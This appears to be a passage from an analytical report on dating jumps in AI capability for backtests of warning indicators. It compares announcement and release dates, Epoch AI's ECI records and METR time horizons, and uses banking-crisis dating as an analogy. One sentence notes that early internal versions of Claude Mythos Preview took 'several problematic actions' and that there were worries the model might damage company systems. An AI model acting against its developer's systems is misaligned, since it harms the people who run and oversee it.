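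The date and score of a jump have to come from the same version of a model. OpenAI's o3 set its ARC-AGI-1 record in December 2024, and the version released in April 2025 did not beat it. METR's time horizon of 121 minutes is for the released version, so its date is April 2025. Pairing that score with the December date would credit OpenAI with a result that nobody had measured in December.

### A model without a general release

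Claude Mythos Preview has an unusually well-documented history, but it has had no general release. Anthropic first made an early version available to its staff on 24 February 2026. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and gave access only to partner organisations, for defensive cybersecurity. Unless the system card states otherwise, its results are for the final version, so they show what the model could do by 7 April, but not how much of that the February version could already do.

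METR independently tested an early version of Claude Mythos in March, before the announcement, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and added the result to its public page on 8 May, 31 days after the announcement.

If only general releases count, Mythos Preview never enters the record series. Its gain would appear with the first generally available model to match it, perhaps Claude Fable 5 in June, so the list would show the episode two months later and under another model's name.

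### How databases reduce this to one date

Epoch AI's database of AI models has a single date field, for the "publication, announcement, or release date". The field is filled in for 3,718 of 3,731 models, but its definition would allow o3 to be dated to either its announcement on 20 December or its release on 16 April. Epoch AI enters the 15th if only the month is known and 1 July if only the year is known. The first convention can be wrong by 16 days and the second by about six months. Errors of this size could change whether an alarm counts as having come in time, although they are harmless in a graph of decades of progress. A researcher using the database should look up the original announcement for every candidate, especially those dated to the 15th of a month or to 1 July.

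METR plots time horizons against release dates and keeps a separate log of when it added each estimate. The log would give poor event dates because METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with estimates for models going back to 2019. Dating jumps by publication would put six years of progress in one month. METR also warns that its page isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 the page had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

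Even the log needs checking. The page went live only on 6 February 2026, although its entries go back to March 2025. It lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as added on 4 April 2025, but METR had already published that model's time horizon in its March 2025 paper.

If AI Impacts knows only that progress occurred between 2010 and 2015, it dates the progress to 2015, the end of the interval. Suppose a metric had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 in 2010, and was next recorded in 2015, at 620. The 20-unit gain equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate, so dating it to 2015 makes it five years ahead of trend. If it actually happened in 2011, it was nine years ahead.

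This convention tends not to overstate the size of a jump, but it can make a warning indicator look better than it was. An alarm in 2012 would seem to come three years before the jump, although it came a year after. The convention can also make the next jump look too large, because less time seems to have passed since the last record and earlier progress seems slower. For a backtest, it is better to record the earliest and latest possible dates of the jump. An alarm before the earliest date is in time, one after the latest date is late, and one in between is undecided.

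### An alarm on 1 February 2025

Suppose an indicator gave an alarm on 1 February 2025, and an alarm counts as a hit if an episode follows within six months. If the list of episodes uses release dates, the alarm is a hit, because o3 was released 74 days later. But o3 had been announced 43 days before the alarm, so if the list uses announcement dates, the indicator missed o3, and the alarm is false unless another episode followed by the end of July.

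The alarm might even have been a reaction to o3. An indicator based on investment, news coverage or researchers' opinions could easily have risen in January because OpenAI had just shown impressive results. A test that used the release date would wrongly count that reaction as a prediction.

The same can happen with Mythos Preview. An alarm on 15 March 2026 would come 19 days after the first internal use on 24 February, 23 days before the announcement and 54 days before METR published its estimate. A developer could have acted on an alarm raised before 24 February, but the March alarm would still have been useful to the public.

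### How the date changes the size

The size formula subtracts the time since the previous record, so dating a jump one day earlier adds one day to its size, as long as the previous record and the prior rate stay the same. Dating o1 from the publication of its scores instead of its release would add 84 days. Dating Mythos Preview from its first internal use instead of its announcement adds 42 days, which is why its lead rose from 5.1 months to 6.5 in the earlier calculation.

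However, that calculation compares an internal date for Mythos Preview with release dates for Anthropic's earlier models. The staff presumably had those models before release too. If they had each one for 42 days before release, every date would move back equally and the lead would return to 5.1 months. A researcher can use internal dates to measure the jump's size fairly only if they have them for the earlier records as well.

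An early date can also merge two gains into one. The earlier comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, released on 24 February 2025) with o3 (121 minutes) can illustrate this. Suppose the record before them was 40 minutes, set on 5 December 2024, and the time horizon doubled every 131 days. The table assumes, only for illustration, that the December version of o3 would also have scored 121 minutes.

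| Dates used | Record | Gain in days of earlier progress | Days elapsed | Days ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77 | 81 | −4 |
| Release | o3 | 132 | 51 | 81 |
| Announcement | o3 | 209 | 15 | 194 |

When models are dated by release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is on trend and o3 is less than three months ahead of trend. Using announcement dates instead puts o3 first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer sets a record. The whole rise from 40 to 121 minutes is then attributed to o3, which is more than six months ahead of trend. If an episode must be at least six months ahead of trend to count, switching to announcement dates adds one to the list, although no model's score has changed.

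Of the 194 days, 77 come from adding the two leads (−4 and 81), and the other 117 fall between o3's announcement and its release. Merging alone would have left o3 well below the six-month minimum.

### When several releases are one episode

The versions of o1 that OpenAI released between September and December 2024 should count as one episode at most. Otherwise an indicator could score several hits for predicting a single advance. The same goes for a model that a company sells in several sizes or with different safeguards.

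Releases by different developers are harder to group. One method groups each record with the previous one if they are no more than a set number of days apart. If all three models in the last example set records on their release dates, a 60-day limit puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 in one group and leaves o1 on its own. A 90-day limit puts all three in one group that lasts 132 days. If developers kept setting records every two months, a group formed with the 90-day limit would never end.

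Counting from the first record in the group prevents this. With a 90-day limit, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are in the same group, because they came 81 days apart, and o3 starts a new one. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not ahead of trend in the example, so there is no reason to include it in a jump. A group should contain only records that are ahead of trend, though some of them may be too small to count as episodes alone.

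On the slow benchmark from earlier, one model raised the record in July and another raised it the next January, and their gains passed the two-year minimum only when combined. An alarm in October would be in time if we dated the episode to the second model, but late if we dated it to the first. I would date such a group to its first model, because an indicator that depends on public scores might have risen in October simply in response to that model.

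The length of the window should depend on how long an alarm stays valid. If an alarm counts for six months, it will often cover two episodes only a month apart, and scoring both as hits would count one piece of evidence twice. Grouping everything within six months of the first record largely avoids this, but it allows at most two episodes to start in a year and can merge unrelated advances. With a shorter window, the researcher should allow each alarm only one hit. Repeating the backtest with windows half and twice as long would show how much the result depends on the window's length.

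### Four lists of banking crises

Economists have had similar trouble dating banking crises, although they have far more events to work with. Boyd, De Nicolò and Loukoianova (2010), in *Banking Crises and Crisis Dating*, compared four well-known lists, all based on the same earlier one. The rate of disagreement between any two lists over the years crises began ranged from 23.0% to 49.5%. Only 41 starting dates appeared in all four.

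Boyd and colleagues argue that the lists mostly record when governments responded to a crisis, because their compilers relied on government sources. To date the underlying trouble, they looked for years when growth in bank lending was in the lowest quarter, or the lowest tenth, of their international data. These slumps predicted crises in all four lists. Similar measures based on bank deposits did much worse.

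They conclude that the official dates come after the shock. That is plausible, but lending can also fall because fewer businesses want loans during a recession, and a slump in lending may be a cause of the later crisis rather than its beginning.

The choice of date affected findings about what makes crises likely. Earlier studies had found more crises in countries with deposit insurance, which some economists took as evidence that insured banks take more risks. Boyd and colleagues found the same relationship with three of the four lists, but found no relationship between deposit insurance and slumps in lending or deposits. Insurance may therefore make governments more likely to step in without making banks more likely to get into trouble.

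Results on bank concentration, or how far a few banks dominate a country's market, also changed. An earlier study based on one of the lists had found fewer crises in concentrated markets. In their own country data, Boyd and colleagues found no significant relationship between concentration and crises using any of the lists, but slumps were more common in concentrated markets. When they used data on individual banks, they found more crises in concentrated markets with all four lists, so dating doesn't fully explain the difference.

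Two of the lists gave no crisis durations, so Boyd and colleagues had to take those from the other two. Some researchers keep only the first year of each crisis, which removes 10% to 15% of the available data and requires deciding when one crisis ends and another begins.

Releasing an AI model is likewise a decision made after the underlying event. An indicator that picks up leaks about finished models might predict release dates very well, just as slumps in lending predict official crisis dates. That would help people prepare for a launch, but it wouldn't show that anyone could foresee the capability before it existed. If a list gives several dates for each event, researchers can tell whether an indicator predicts the capability or only its release. *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018), which updates one of the four lists, takes a similar approach. It covers 151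 crises and records both their dates and the policy responses.

### Matching the date to the use

The announcement is the natural date for testing whether an indicator anticipates public surprise, since people can't be surprised by a score they haven't seen. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and o3 on 20 December 2024, before the public could use either model.

For risks inside a laboratory, the relevant date is the first internal use. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before giving Mythos Preview to staff widely, because it was worried that the model might damage the company's systems. The system card describes several problematic actions by early internal versions. An alarm in late March would have come before the announcement but a month too late for the people deciding whether to use the model internally.

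Such dates are scarce, and a list of only the models that have them would mostly cover the companies that disclose the most. For other models, the researcher can enter an interval that ends with the announcement. This leaves some alarms undecided, but using the release date instead would count some late alarms as hits.

Release dates suit a test of effects on users, such as changes in employment or an increase in fraud, as long as the release reached the users in question. GPT-4 was available to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March 2023, but developers had to join a waiting list. Mythos Preview could start to affect Anthropic's partners on 7 April 2026, while most other people had to wait for a later model.

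Dates of evaluations and database entries are more useful for dating the indicator than for dating the event. Epoch AI aims to add major models to its database within two weeks of release. METR took 15 days to publish a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and more than two months for Gemini 3 Pro. An indicator calculated from METR's estimates could not have included Opus 4.6 until 20 February 2026. A backtest that includes the estimate from 5 February, when the model was released, adds 15 days of warning that nobody relying on METR's page could have had.

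## One series of AI records counted under different rules

Epoch AI publishes an ECI score, an uncertainty interval and a release date for each model it has scored. The records run from GPT-4, at 125.82 in March 2023, to GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.29 in April 2026. That is long enough to apply several event rules to the same scores and compare the episodes identified under each rule.

On six days in this period, more than one new model beat the old record. Counting only the best model from each day prevents a single launch from counting as two records and leaves 17 records, including GPT-4.

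The last two columns of the table show how many months ahead of trend each record was, using the years-ahead formula. One column starts the trend at GPT-4 and the other at Claude 3 Opus, which took the record from GPT-4. In both, the prior rate is the average rate from the starting model to the last record before the event. The scores and dates are Epoch AI's. The table's other figures, and the sizes and counts below, are calculated from those scores and dates.

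| Date | Record model | ECI | Gain | Days since last record | Months ahead, from GPT-4 | Months ahead, from Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.82 | – | – | – | – |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.86 | 1.04 | 352 | – | – |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.57 | 0.71 | 40 | 6.6 | – |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.78 | 1.21 | 34 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | 1.22 | 38 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
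| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.56 | 6.56 | 84 | 21.2 | 4.9 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.74 | 6.18 | 96 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.92 | 2.18 | 98 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 147.10 | 2.18 | 22 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 148.04 | 0.94 | 55 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 1.96 | 58 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.48 | 0.48 | 61 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
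| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.43 | 2.95 | 42 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.72 | 1.29 | 23 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.85 | 1.13 | 56 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.91 | 2.06 | 28 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | 3.38 | 49 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The largest lead is on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini together. Surprisingly, the smaller model has the higher score (136.56 against 135.85), so it holds the record. With the trend starting at GPT-4, the calculation is

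prior rate = (130.00 − 125.82) / 464 days = 0.00901 points a day, or 3.29 a year

time the gain would have taken = (136.56 − 130.00) / 0.00901 = 728 days

lead = 728 − 84 = 644 days, or about 21 months.

### Starting before or after the slow year

Starting the trend at Claude 3 Opus raises the prior rate to 10.2 points a year and reduces the same lead to about five months. The difference comes from excluding the year after GPT-4's release, when the record hardly rose. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and no later model in Epoch AI's analysis led for more than 98.

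Both starting points are defensible. Starting at GPT-4 uses every record in the table and includes the slow year, which is also part of the history. Starting at Claude 3 Opus better reflects the pace just before September 2024, though it covers only 112 days. A researcher who fixed the window's length in advance could get either result, because any window of about 7 to 18 months before 12 September 2024 starts at Claude 3 Opus, while a two-year window starts at GPT-4.

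The median of the slopes between every pair of earlier records gives a lead of 7.1 months. That is still more than six months, but only a third of the figure from GPT-4.

The slow year also makes the small gains that followed it count as more months ahead of trend. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.71-point gain in April 2024 counts as 6.6 months, while GPT-5.5 Pro's 3.38-point gain two years later counts as only 2.2. By 2026 the baseline included the rapid progress of late 2024, so each point corresponded to much less time.

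No record after 2024 is as much as three months ahead on either baseline. This is still true if the trend starts at o1, when the largest lead is 2.5 months, for o3. Progress was quick in 2025 and early 2026, but too steady for any single record to stand out. The table gives no score for Claude Mythos Preview, so it can't show whether that model would have stood out.

### Changing the bar and the date

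The number of episodes falls quickly as the minimum size rises. With a three-month minimum, the GPT-4 baseline gives five episodes, all in 2024, and the Claude 3 Opus baseline gives one. A one-year minimum leaves one episode on the GPT-4 baseline and none on the Claude 3 Opus baseline, and a ten-year minimum leaves none on either. Lowering the minimum to two months would add o3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro on the GPT-4 baseline and nothing on the Claude 3 Opus baseline.

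At the index's rate of growth before September 2024, a ten-year lead would have required a gain of about 34 points at once, nearly as much as the index gained in all three years.

The count also depends on the date used for o1. OpenAI first published results for o1 on 12 September 2024, three months before the version in Epoch AI's table. Assigning the score of 142.74 to that earlier date raises the gain from 6.56 points to 12.74. The lead is then about 3.6 years on the GPT-4 baseline and just over one year on the Claude 3 Opus baseline. With a one-year threshold, the Claude 3 Opus baseline now has one episode instead of none.

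The next table counts the episodes under each combination.

| Minimum lead | From GPT-4, o1 in December | From Claude 3 Opus, o1 in December | From GPT-4, o1 in September | From Claude 3 Opus, o1 in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 months | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier date lowers two of the counts on the GPT-4 baseline because it merges the September and December episodes into one.

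The September columns use a score of 142.74 for o1, which belongs to the released version and may not match the one OpenAI announced. The columns assume that the two versions were equally capable, which is plausible but unproven.

Using the separate publication-date column in Epoch AI's table can date records too early. The column lists o1 at 5 December 2024 and o3 at 20 December. It also lists the September 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scores 132.71, at 15 February 2024, when Google announced the original. Sorting the table by this column would therefore show a record of 132.71 in February, seven months before that version came out.

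With these dates, 12 September 2024 goes from 21 months ahead of trend on the GPT-4 baseline to slightly behind it. The only episodes of three months or more are then o1 (7.6 months) and o3 (4.8 months), which fall 15 days apart in December. The o3 figure has the same fault, because its score comes from the released version. Using these dates therefore shouldn't count as another defensible rule.

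### Which episodes hold up

September 2024 counts as an episode in 10 of the grid's 16 cells. It is missing from the four cells with a ten-year bar and from two that use the Claude 3 Opus baseline and date o1 to December. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o appear as episodes in four cells each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two. The December release of o1 counts as a separate episode in two cells.

GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appear only with the GPT-4 baseline, and their gains are only 0.7 to 1.2 points. Epoch AI sometimes revises scores by more than that. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology site, reported a score of 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April and May 2026, ProPakistani reported 160 in June, and the table now gives 161.29. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)*, a page from when the index drew on just over 42 benchmarks, gives that model 128. The newer table gives it 128.78, a change about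 as large as GPT-4 Turbo's whole gain.

Revisions can also add or remove a record. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In the newer table, Fable 5 has 161.00 but is 0.29 points behind, so it never held the record. Epoch AI refits the index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven newly added benchmarks feed into the index. Epoch AI says refits rarely change the ranking much, but a rule that measures one-point gaps between neighbouring models can give a different result even when the ranking barely changes.

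GPT-4's score is a larger source of doubt, because every size on the first baseline depends on it and its interval runs from 121.38 to 133.35. If GPT-4 is at the lower end, the prior rate is much higher, and the sizes for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all fall below two months. The size for September 2024 drops to about 9 months and the size for o1 to about 4. A score that low is plausible, because the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.73.

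At the upper end, 133.35, GPT-4 would have kept the record until September 2024. There would then be only one record before o1-mini's, which isn't enough to calculate a prior rate, so the rule couldn't score the jump.

September 2024 also stands out when each record is compared with the trend and scatter of earlier ones. A line of best fit through the five earlier records predicts 129.4 for o1-mini's date, and o1-mini's estimate is 5.4 standard errors above that, outside the 95% limit of 3.18. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 fall within the 95% intervals predicted from their own predecessors, and GPT-4 Turbo has too few predecessors to test. However, the calculation uses only the scatter of the point estimates and ignores the uncertainty in each one. The interval around Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimate reaches 137.45, which is above o1-mini's estimate, so the jump is less certain than 5.4 standard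 errors suggests.

The most serious problem for the September 2024 date again involves Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the 2024 acceleration, that model set a record of 132.3 in May 2024. In the newer table, the May version scores only 127.12 and sets no record. The earlier list probably had a single entry for the model, with the May date and roughly the September version's score.

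Putting the value 132.3 back into the series at 14 May 2024 moves the largest jump from o1-mini in September to Gemini 1.5 Pro in May. On the GPT-4 baseline, Gemini 1.5 Pro is then about 17 months ahead of trend and o1-mini about 5. On the Claude 3 Opus baseline, Gemini is 4.4 months ahead and o1-mini is two months behind. An alarm in July 2024 would therefore come before the largest jump in the newer edition of the data and after it in the older one. September is the better date if the newer table has the versions right, which seems likely because it lists them separately. But a jump that appears under many counting rules in one table may no longer appear once the compiler reorganises the table.

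### The jump that the table can't score

GPT-4 may be the release most people would name as a jump in AI capability, but it can't appear in any cell of the grid because the table has scores from only one earlier date, too few to calculate a prior rate. Those scores belong to four LLaMA models from Meta, all dated 24 February 2023, and the best of them is 109.35. GPT-4 scored 16 points more 18 days later.

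The gap of 18 days is also misleading, because the best model available on the day before GPT-4's release was not necessarily a LLaMA model. OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 models in 2022, and the table lists them without scores.

Epoch AI's scores for models from before GPT-4 are too uncertain to fill the gap. Epoch AI separately compares the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using benchmarks that were prominent at the time. It finds dramatic improvements in both cases but notes that no single objective measure covers such long periods. The comparison supports the impression that GPT-4 was a large advance, but it doesn't provide a single series of records because the benchmarks differ between the two periods.

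An alarm in late 2022 might have been an excellent warning of GPT-4, but a researcher using a list made from this table would score it as false. The researcher should start the backtest later to leave such alarms out, and should not add GPT-4 to the list by hand.

### Showing the result under every defensible rule

A grid like the one above is a small version of a method that psychologists use for choices in data analysis. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, start from the problem that results often depend on decisions that are defensible but arbitrary. A specification is one complete set of such decisions. Simonsohn and colleagues propose three steps:

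1. List the specifications that are justified by theory, statistically valid and not redundant.
2. Plot all the results, so readers can see which decisions change them.
3. Test all the specifications jointly.

A specification curve usually plots the results from smallest to largest, with marks underneath showing the choices behind each one. Multiverse analysis is similar, but some researchers distinguish the two by their graphs and by the specification curve's use of statistical inference, according to FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis*. *Specification Curve*, which presents an earlier version of the method, applied it to three published findings and found that one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

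For a backtest, the result to plot is the indicator's score, and the number of episodes is only an intermediate step. Suppose an indicator gave one alarm on 1 July 2024 that stayed valid for six months. The ten-year bar is not worth including, since anyone could tell in advance that it would find nothing. That leaves 12 rules. The alarm catches the following share of the episodes on each list:

| Share of episodes caught | Number of rules |
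|---|---|
| 25% | 1 |
| 33% | 1 |
| 40% | 1 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 6 |
| No episodes, so a false alarm | 2 |

Without misstating anything, the indicator's developer could report that it caught every episode, and a critic could report that it gave a false alarm or missed three quarters of the episodes. In the full table, the low percentages all come from the GPT-4 baseline, where the small gains of spring 2024 count as misses. A reader who thinks those gains are noise can discount those rows.

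Sorting the results doesn't show whether the indicator is any good. The 12 rules use the same 17 records, and the alarm succeeds under ten of them because of one event. A worthless indicator that raised its alarm on a random day between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro would have about a 16% chance of doing so in the six months before 12 September 2024, and would then look robust by succeeding under ten rules.

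This is why the third step matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility* describes a birth-order study in which about 10% of the specifications gave a significant effect. To check whether this was more than chance would produce, the researchers randomly shuffled people's birth-order positions to create 500 datasets with no real effect, then compared the real curve with the simulated ones.

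In a backtest, the researcher can shift the whole alarm series by a random number of days, moving anything that runs off the end to the beginning. This keeps the length and spacing of the alarms but breaks their connection to the episodes. It is better than shuffling individual days, which would break up alarms that may last for months. The researcher can repeat the shift 500 times, score each shifted series under all 12 rules, and count how often a shifted series has an average score at least as good as that of the real one. With only one major episode, hardly any indicator will score clearly better than its shifted versions, so the test will show how weak the evidence is.

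The share of rules under which an episode appears is not a probability either, because it depends on which rules are listed. Adding a nine-month bar would change September 2024's share of 10 out of 16 without adding evidence. Someone can raise or lower the share at will by adding redundant rules, so the list of rules needs to be fixed in advance, as does the rule itself.

### A written rule for this series

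Even with a full grid, the headline result needs one main rule. The template below, filled in for the ECI records, lists what that rule should specify.

| Item | Setting for the ECI records |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Warning of public gains in general capability across the whole field |
| Metric and edition | Epoch AI's ECI table with models up to June 2026, saved with the event list |
| Records | The best-scoring version released each day, if it beats all earlier ones |
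| Prior rate | Average from the first record in the previous 24 months to the last record before the event |
| Too little history | No size if the window has fewer than three records or the record rose less than 4 points in it |
| Minimum size | Six months ahead of trend, and above the 95% prediction interval |
| Date | The release day of the version tested, with any earlier announcement noted beside it |
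| Grouping | Records ahead of trend within six months of an episode belong to that episode, which keeps its first date |
| Step or slope change | Undecided until there are two later records at least six months after the episode |
| Alternatives to report | A 12-month window, bars of three months and one year, and o1 dated to September 2024 |
| Period covered | From 21 June 2024, when the record had first risen by 4 points, to the end of June 2026 |

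This rule gives one episode, on 12 September 2024, which was 21 months ahead of trend that day. The lead had grown to about 40 months by 17 December if o1, which belongs to the same group, is included. The rule excludes the smaller gains of spring 2024 because the record had not yet risen by 4 points.

The 4-point requirement reflects the likely error in a frontier score, but September 2024 passes it only narrowly, with a rise of 4.18 points. Either requiring 5 points or using the 12-month window would leave the list empty. The settings were filled in with the leads already known, so they illustrate a complete rule but do not independently confirm the episode.
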